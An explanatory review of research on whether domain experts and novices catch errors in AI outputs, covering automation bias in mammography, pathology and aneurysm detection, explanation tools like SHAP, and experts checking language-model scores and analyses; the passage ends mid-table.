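Incorrect explanations can also affect people after they stop using the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both while they worked with the model and when they worked alone afterwards. The participants had apparently learned from the explanations, including the parts that were wrong. An organisation that uses explanations to make up for missing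 expertise could therefore train its staff to repeat the model's mistakes.

### Does knowing about machine learning help instead?

People who build models know how models tend to fail, which might make up for not knowing the subject. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave a faulty classifier for ten bird species to 18 machine-learning practitioners, none of whom had expert knowledge of birds.

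The researchers had planted faults in the training data. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no photograph of any other species did, so the model learned to look for cacti. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed the red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

In one-hour sessions, the practitioners looked for such faults and suggested fixes. They could see heatmaps of the pixels behind each label and lists of the features the model used most. They could also see which labels were wrong, because the software compared them with the true ones. Their task was therefore to diagnose errors rather than spot them.

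Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded, and on average they found 3.5 faults with suitable fixes. Some suggested splitting male and female grosbeaks into separate classes. Those with experience of image models generally found more faults, while some without it didn't know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced people found fewer than two, partly because they didn't want to investigate the model through its features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their published comparison, which makes experience look more useful than it was.

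Even the successful practitioners needed information about birds. Anyone can see that a cactus isn't part of a woodpecker, but judging whether a model is using the right part of the bird takes some knowledge. The practitioners found it hard to interpret heatmaps for species they didn't know, so they turned to written lists of features and a reference page on what experts look for in each species. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much these tools improved on the practitioners' usual methods.

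The practitioners also tended to overlook cases where the model was right for the wrong reason. If the model recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the picture, the label is still correct, and most of the practitioners didn't question such labels until the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that if a label was correct, the model must have relied on sensible features of the image. An ornithologist checking individual labels would miss this fault too, because no label would be wrong until a woodpecker appeared without a cactus. Finding the fault takes both someone who thinks to check how the model works and someone who knows which features it should rely on.

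More experience with machine learning may not make people better at reading explanations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The participants used a popular tool called SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. SHAP estimates how much each fact about a passenger, such as age or ticket class, contributed to the prediction. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

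Novices got 80.9% of the questions right and experts 74.2%, although the two groups were about equally confident. With so few people, the margin of error on this difference is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the novices may not have been better. Studying the charts closely also helped people answer the questions, and the novices did this while the experts often didn't. The gap in experience wasn't very large either, since all the participants were between 21 and 30 years old.

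The difference in how the groups worked is more informative than their scores. Experts started with their own ideas about the data and used SHAP mainly to check them. Many distrusted it because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values, and several blamed it for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two correctly separated these problems. Novices treated the charts as the truth and based their understanding on them. Naqvi and colleagues describe this as overuse by novices and underuse by experts.

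Misreading a chart is especially risky for people who rely on it this heavily. One novice recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive and judged that a prediction fitted this pattern, while another correctly read from the charts that women were more likely to survive. Such mistakes are common with explanations of all kinds. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which people took an explanation of one output as a description of the whole model, or read more into a heatmap than it could support. In this case, though, anyone who knew that women and children had priority for the Titanic's lifeboats would have had reason to look at the chart again, even without knowing anything about SHAP.

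## Why do experts sometimes accept a model's wrong answer?

Experts are most likely to accept a model's wrong answer when the case is hard and they see the answer before they have settled on their own. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists categorized fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when software suggested the wrong category. Experience usually reduces such mistakes, but how much seems to depend on the kind of error, the difficulty of the case and what people have come to expect from the software.

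### From checking labels to making diagnoses

In the digit studies, participants only had to say whether a label was right, and most could read the digit at a glance. A radiologist reading a mammogram, however, has to reach a diagnosis, and radiologists often disagree about the same scan. The software's suggestion may also be on the screen from the start, like the list of candidate faces a passport officer checks.

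When a case is hard, it makes sense for an expert to take a model's suggestion seriously. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a lump is cancer, so the odds are 3 to 7. Software that is right 90% of the time then calls it cancer. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's, the odds should rise ninefold to 27 to 7, or a 79% chance, and the radiologist should change their mind. If the software is right only 70% of the time, the odds become even. A radiologist who doesn't know how accurate the software is can't tell which conclusion to draw.

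People can accept a model's wrong answer because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own, so accepting a wrong answer isn't always a sign of bad judgement.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mistake people can make when they rely on a model. A commission error is adopting the model's wrong answer, and an omission error is missing a problem because the model didn't flag it.

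Experts may accept a model's wrong answer partly for reasons that have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

### Where people look

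A model's suggestion can change which parts of an image a person examines. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program got wrong.

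| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program missed: median share readers caught | 71% | 39% |
| Normal scans the program flagged: median share readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

When the program failed to mark a cancer, readers moved their eyes around less, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. The researchers think readers searched less hard when the program hadn't highlighted the right area.

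That may be part of the explanation, but the change was tiny. Readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case with no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Over that time, the difference comes to less than one fixation, which hardly seems enough to explain a 32-point fall in the share of cancers caught. Something important might still not show up in the average, such as readers failing to look at the one spot that mattered.

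Readers also flagged fewer scans in the second round, both normal and abnormal. They may simply have become more reluctant to flag a scan. No group read the scans twice without AI, so we can't tell whether this would have happened anyway.

Searching less isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would be dangerous if the cancer were in an area the program hadn't marked. The effect also varies between tasks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software drew boxes on the image, and their gaze changed differently from the mammogram readers' gaze.

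### How people weigh what they see

People who examine an image thoroughly may still let a suggestion pull their judgement towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and they often measure it with the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

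Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI program's estimates on the screen. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had a weight of 0.44.

This can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some genetic tests are reliable only when at least 25% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. In an invented example, the true figure is 20% and a pathologist estimates exactly that, but the program's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist gives the program a weight of 0.44, they move 0.44 of the way from 20 to 40, reach about 29%, and wrongly conclude that the sample has enough tumour cells.

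In the experiment, wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of the 25% line in 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), and correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the right side in 29. Wrong advice misled participants at a higher rate than 7%, because the 560 judgements include many in which the program was right. On average, though, participants' estimates were closer to the truth with the program than without it.

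The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the program's influence. Pathologists who ignored the program and made a fresh estimate would still tend to move towards its estimate, because both are estimates of the same true figure. A weight near a half may also be rational. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should move about halfway towards sincere, independent advice, although they usually move only about 30% of the way.

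Experience slightly reduced the pathologists' reliance on the program. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each of three steps up in experience, from under 5 years to over 15. A ten-second countdown raised the weight they gave the program's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, links complacency to having several tasks compete for a person's attention. The pathologists had only one task, so competing tasks can't be the only cause of over-reliance.

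### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well experience protects radiologists from accepting wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating in which low numbers mean benign and high numbers mean probable cancer. The suggestions were right for all ten practice mammograms but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

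| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers got between five and six right on average, and inexperienced readers between two and three. Over all 40 mammograms, the very experienced readers scored about 71%, the moderately experienced 64% and the inexperienced 62%. A person who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

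These gaps don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists weren't tested without AI, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the very experienced readers would have scored 65% on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

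The practice round probably made the problem worse. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a reader could reasonably conclude that the system was right at least 90% of the time, but it was wrong on 30% of the cases that followed. In the earlier example, that belief would be enough to overturn a moderately confident opinion.

Radiologists can follow some wrong suggestions and still do better with AI overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

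### Brain scans with false alarms

Experience seemed to protect people much better in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans: three trainees with no more than a year in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists.

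Everyone read each scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained a false alarm, in which the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Readers had to look at the program's marks before the original images. They then rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (aneurysm certainly present).

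| Readers | False alarms rated 1 without AI | False alarms rated 1 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 false alarms when they used the AI program, compared with 9 without it. But the program also helped them find every real aneurysm, up from 69% on their own.

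Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the program even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. An expert may therefore act on a wrong answer without believing it, and better diagnostic skill wouldn't prevent that.

### Why did the very experienced readers do better on the brain scans?

Chance may explain some of the difference. The very experienced group in the aneurysm study had three radiologists, who each judged ten false alarms. If the 30 ratings with AI and the 30 without it were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 24 percentage points either way. Comparing the same readers on the same scans narrows that margin, but having only three readers widens it. The program could have had a moderate effect on very experienced radiologists in general even if these three showed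 none.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared each reader's ratings with and without AI, which isolates the effect of a false alarm fairly well. Dratsch and colleagues compared readers' results after correct and incorrect suggestions, so the gap they found includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of incorrect ones.

A false alarm may also be easier to check than a wrong category. It marks one spot, where an expert can recognise a harmless loop in a vessel. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole mammogram, so an expert can't tell that it is wrong by looking at a single spot.

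Whether experts accept a model's wrong answer may depend most on whether the model missed a problem or raised a false alarm. Despite their long experience, the screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues caught far fewer cancers when the program missed them, but they were no more likely to flag normal scans when it raised false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern when the suggested category was too high, with inexperienced readers scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of bias and very experienced readers 1.2.

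Resistance to false alarms may be only part of the explanation, though. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the program had made three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, in which case they were partly following the program rather than overruling it.

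The aneurysm study tested only false alarms. Many of its readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. That assumption could be dangerous if the program did miss one. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial warning that radiologists who are used to a system that works well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

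### Trainees who already knew the answer

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten early-stage radiology residents with ten advanced ones, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either reasonable or badly wrong.

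| Residents | Correct recommendation, reasonable estimate | Correct recommendation, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When a case was really cancer, wrong estimates cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

Advanced residents resisted wrong advice almost completely, while very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did not, probably because the residents had an easier task. They read written descriptions of the scans, so they didn't have to find anything in an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. Most of them apparently knew the answer already, much as fluent readers do with digits. If so, people resist wrong advice when they can solve the particular case without help, and years of experience matter only as far as they provide that ability.

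In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast-imaging experience first rate real mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. At least four weeks later, the residents saw the images again, along with their own earlier ratings and the output of an AI program. They changed only 9.7% of their ratings. Of the cases that two experts judged suspicious, the share that the residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

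The low rate of change doesn't prove that the residents resisted bad advice, since they had no reason to change a rating when the program agreed with them. They might also have improved by looking at the images twice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides a more direct test, in which participants judged X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students.

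These losses are much smaller than the 32-point fall among the screening readers, which suggests that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may help. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to do this and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring. But the studies used different images, readers and measures. A proper test would give similar readers the same cases and vary only when the AI's suggestion appears.

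### Experts also reject right answers

Accepting a model's wrong outputs is called over-reliance, and rejecting its right ones is called under-reliance. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, a person who ignored the model would avoid automation bias but lose the model's help.

In the mammogram study, readers gave the wrong category to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the system had suggested the right one. Inexperienced readers were about as likely to replace a right suggestion with a wrong category (20.3%) as they were to correct a wrong suggestion (19.8%).

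Very experienced readers rejected 17.7% of the right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones. If these count as false alarms and hits, their d′, a measure of how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones, is about 0.8, compared with about zero for the inexperienced readers. Both values are slightly too low, because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category isn't counted as a hit. Experience seems to have improved readers' ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because if it had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected more right suggestions too.

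People may also be quicker to overrule a machine than a colleague. Many breast-screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a person or an AI program gave the first opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if the program had given it. However, second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the program had correctly flagged. The program raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with it (80.8% compared with 85.0%).

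### Early mistakes can ruin an expert's trust

A bad first impression may be one cause of under-reliance. Nourani, King and Ragan tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), using photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. They analysed results from 111 people. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

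All the participants saw the same 40 photographs with labels from a simulated classifier. 19 of the labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw the wrong ones first. All of them rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

Novices trusted the system whether they saw its correct labels or its errors first, as one would expect from people who can't see most of the errors. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Experts who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly during the long run of correct labels that followed. One of them noticed that the system had improved but called its early mistakes "too scandalous". Of the 27 experts in this group, 11 wrote that they didn't trust the system at all, and 5 thought their trust had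 fallen over time.

This doesn't show that the distrustful experts made worse decisions. The system was wrong more than half the time, so low trust in it was reasonable. The participants rated how confident they were in each label, but Nourani and colleagues report only their trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy. The experts may have distrusted the system as a whole and still recognised every correct label, since they could judge the beetle photographs themselves. A bad first impression should matter more when experts can't easily check the answer.

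### Practising on a model's mistakes

If people trust models too much because they haven't seen the models fail, practice at finding errors might help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this idea with 234 people recruited online. They read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the practice and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of the ten each time.

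In the practice session, three of the four groups debugged the AI's output on eight reviews. They judged whether its answer was right, corrected the highlights where they thought it necessary, and then received feedback. Each group saw the eight reviews in a different order. The control group worked on eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

| People who practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
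| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |

He and colleagues had hoped that people would learn when to rely on the AI. Instead, the participants relied on it less and became slightly less accurate. Across all four groups, participants thought the AI was right about 58% of the time, but they would have done much better by copying it.

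The practice session may have led participants to underestimate the AI. The researchers made it wrong on half the practice reviews so that people would become more critical and wouldn't learn its true accuracy. But a participant who took the session as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was little better than chance. In the mammogram study, by contrast, the system was right on all ten practice cases, which made it look better than it was. Reliance fell most noticeably in the group that saw the AI's worst mistakes first, although the order had no statistically significant effect.

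He and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Participants may have overestimated their own ability to spot fake reviews, or correcting the highlights may have made the AI's reasoning seem less plausible.

The practice may not have caused the decline. The researchers found no significant difference in how reliance changed across the four groups, including the control group. People spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so some of them may simply have been tired.

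The participants also had little expertise to apply. They received written guidelines on spotting fake reviews but only eight examples with feedback, which is very few for learning such a difficult skill. Debugging practice might work better for people who can recognise the errors themselves, especially if the model fails as often during practice as it does in real use. The experiment by He and colleagues tested neither condition.

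## Does expertise still help when the output is written by a language model?

Experts catch some of the errors in what language models write but miss many, and the few studies that compare them with novices don't show a clear advantage for experts. In one experiment, people with teaching experience caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's marks for teaching videos. Some models are now more accurate than the people who check them, so an expert who disagrees with such a model may well be wrong.

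### What changes when the output is a piece of work?

An image of a digit contains everything a reader needs to judge its label. Language models produce essay marks, calculations and whole reports, which are harder to check.

Often there is no single true answer. Two good teachers can give the same lesson a 3 and a 4 without either being wrong, so a checker can't treat every difference as an error. Errors can also be local. A 40-page analysis might be sound except for one bad assumption on page 6, so it makes little sense to judge the whole thing right or wrong. The evidence may also be outside the text, in a dataset or a cited paper, and readers will only check it if they already suspect the sentence.

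A language model's writing has few signs of its errors, because the model usually writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In a student's essay, clumsy wording often marks the place where the student got confused.

### Experts caught fewer than half of the planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for its scores. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

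The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. The final comparison used 26 planted errors and 80 scores within a point of the reference score. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as flagging the score.

| AI score | Share flagged by experts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10% |
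| Wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Wrong by 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

The experts failed to flag 45% of the errors even when the score was off by four points. On a five-point scale, an error that large turns the worst possible score into the best, or the reverse.

Dong and colleagues don't calculate d′, the measure of how well people separate wrong outputs from right ones, but their two rates are enough to work it out:

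d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

c = −½ (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

The researchers also report that a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time. If the ratings for errors and for correct scores follow bell curves of equal width, that would mean a d′ of about 1.05, which is close to the other estimate.

For comparison, d′ was about 3.4 when English speakers judged ordinary digits and 1.1 when they judged Kannada numerals. The teachers' d′ depends heavily on how large the researchers made the errors, so it doesn't show that teachers judge an AI's marks no better than English speakers judge Kannada numerals. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, d′ is about 0.7 for two-point errors and 1.4 for four-point errors. The "correct" scores could also be a point off, so some of the false alarms may have been fair objections.

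The biggest difference is that the experts disagreed among themselves, while people hardly ever disagree when identifying a 6. When the experts scored the videos alone, their scores for the same quality in the same video typically differed from the average by about a point. An AI score two points from the reference could therefore be very close to an expert's own score, and that expert would have no reason to suspect an error.

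On the other hand, the researchers left out planted errors that took outside knowledge to recognise, so experts might catch even fewer in real use. The study had no novices, so it can't show how much teaching experience helped.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

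Keeping the original score was usually the right response here. For example, an expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 should have kept the 4. Only 17% of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 revisions across 312 judgements.

Noticing an error without acting on it would matter much more if the AI's score stood unless someone changed it. A teacher might disagree with a mark but let it stand because overruling it means writing a justification. The experiment didn't test this, since the experts could rate the AI's scores but not correct them.

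The revision figures also look odd. If experts revised 17% of the 960 judgements on correct AI scores, they made about 163 revisions. The researchers report that all of these fell on 19% of the scores, which is about 15 scores, or 180 judgements. Nearly every expert would have had to revise each of those 15 scores while nobody revised any of the other 65, which is hard to believe of people working independently.

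After the experts saw the AI's unaltered scores, their average error relative to the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But a researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.08 to 0.10 points when measured against averages of the experts' original scores. Nobody rescored the videos without AI, so even this smaller improvement might come from considering the videos a second time.

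### Tutors rejected more advice, both good and bad

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Both groups took a short lesson on effective praise, such as praising effort rather than talent, and then judged whether tutors' responses to students used it. They judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

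The researchers report that tutors were wrong on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 74% for non-tutors. But these averages include the round without AI, when there was no advice to follow, so it is clearer to look at each round separately.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
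| Mistaken where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Mistaken where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice from the AI raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the non-tutors' by 26. Correct advice lowered the tutors' error rate by 7 points and the non-tutors' by 11.5. So non-tutors followed the AI more in both cases, and they gained more overall because it was usually right. Both groups would have done better if they had copied it every time.

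The tutors were no better than the non-tutors at telling good advice from bad. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors only rejected advice more readily, with a criterion of 0.71 compared with 1.03 for the non-tutors. At these rates, the tutors would have outperformed the non-tutors only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

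The tutors may not have been experts in any useful sense. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the public. As with the passport officers, the job title didn't guarantee skill at the task. The study is better evidence about the effects of overconfidence than of real expertise.

The table also shows that the AI tended to fail on the items where people most needed help. Both groups, working alone, made more than twice as many mistakes on the items the AI got wrong as on the others.

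Written reasons made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. When tutors saw its reasoning as well as its verdict, their error rate rose from 66% to 75% on the items it got wrong and fell from 21% to 16% on those it got right. Non-tutors' error rates changed in the same directions. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, although people spent much longer on each item.

### Quiz players recognised the right answer when they saw it

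Experienced quiz players used AI far more successfully than less experienced ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 matches in which 23 players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of each match, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

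| Whose answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Human players alone | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Human players after seeing both AIs | 81.7% |

Players gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt a right AI answer 3.9% of the time.

These rates are much lower than in the tutoring study, probably because a short factual answer is easy to check once someone has suggested it. In one match, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They said nitrogen. One AI agreed, while the other reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 can see that the answer is number 7, nitrogen. Committing to an answer before seeing the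 AIs' suggestions may also have protected the players.

The players did much worse when one AI repeated their mistake and the other was right, failing to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but going with two votes against one is usually sensible. It becomes a problem when the two votes aren't independent, for example because the same clue misled both the players and the AI.

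The players also tended to choose explanations partly because they contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. These superficial features were a worse guide to whether the answer was right than evidence that the explanation showed a real understanding of the question.

The study had no novices, so these results don't show that expertise made the difference. Among the nine teams, skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using AI. One strong team relied on the AIs too little and one weak team too much. But with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

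*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes novices, but its evidence is thin. The researchers gave users of a business software platform two sets of eight exam questions about the platform, with ten minutes per set and an AI assistant to consult. They analysed results from five novices, four intermediate users and four experts, after excluding three experts who never used the assistant. Experts mainly used the assistant to check what they already believed, and more often recognised and ignored its false statements. This is consistent with domain expertise helping, but Li and colleagues don't report how often users recognised and ignored false statements.

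### Some errors don't show up when people read the work

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (October 2026) studied how 20 professionals at a large technology company checked a whole piece of work. Five each were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The researchers classed eight as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own accounts of their skills.

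Each participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, with an AI agent writing the code. The dataset didn't record who had left, and the instructions included this fact. Participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving, and the agent tended to make mistakes at this step.

Suppose the agent defines "likely to leave" as working more than 50 hours a week and rarely meeting a manager. If it then trains a model to predict this label from working hours and meetings, the model will be almost perfectly accurate, but only because it has learned the definition. Its accuracy is no evidence that it can predict who will leave, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

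Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage. None of the 11 people who trained them noticed, though four were experts. Only two participants showed that they had spotted or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Expertise may therefore have been necessary for catching this error, but it was not enough. This conclusion is tentative because there were only eight experts.

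The participants then reviewed another flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to a decision to leave out people who hadn't adopted the software tool under study. But almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence. All 20 people missed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

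The professionals missed these errors with no AI involved, so the problem isn't specific to language models. People read a fluent explanation and don't go back to the number above it. Language models make this worse by producing so many fluent explanations so quickly.

Experts understood their own work better than novices did, averaging 51% to the novices' 22% when asked how their models worked. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several AI agents and run out of time before reviewing the result.

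Understanding also took time. The notebooks of people who understood their work well were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others, so an employer who judged staff only by how much they finished would have preferred the people who couldn't explain their work.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

So far, an expert's objection has counted as correct whenever the researchers considered the output wrong. This works only if the researchers know the right answer. In *EduPanel*, the AI correctly criticized a biology video for putting DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. If the researchers had used the experts' scores as the truth, the AI's criticism would have counted as an error.

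The same thing happens with leading physicists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each.

The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

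*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 model answers that had been marked wrong on six sets of test problems.

| Source of the problems | Cases | Faulty question or answer key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts for the test | 156 | 137 | 4 | 15 |
| Taken from existing exercises and similar sources | 152 | 57 | 91 | 4 |

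The model was actually wrong in only 19 of the 308 cases (6%). This doesn't mean that 94% of experts' objections to a strong model are mistaken, because for four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions that a model had apparently failed on every attempt, and such questions are more likely to have faulty answer keys. Many of the faults were also ambiguities. One question didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four, so the expert and the model could each have been right under a different convention.

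### Why disagreement becomes a weak signal

As models improve, an expert's objection becomes weaker evidence of an error. Suppose an expert gets 95% of problems right, the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and the two give different answers when both are wrong. Over 1,000 problems, they would disagree as follows.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Model wrong | Share of disagreements where the model is wrong |
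|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 335 | 300 | 90% |
| 95% | 98 | 50 | 51% |
| 98% | 69 | 20 | 29% |

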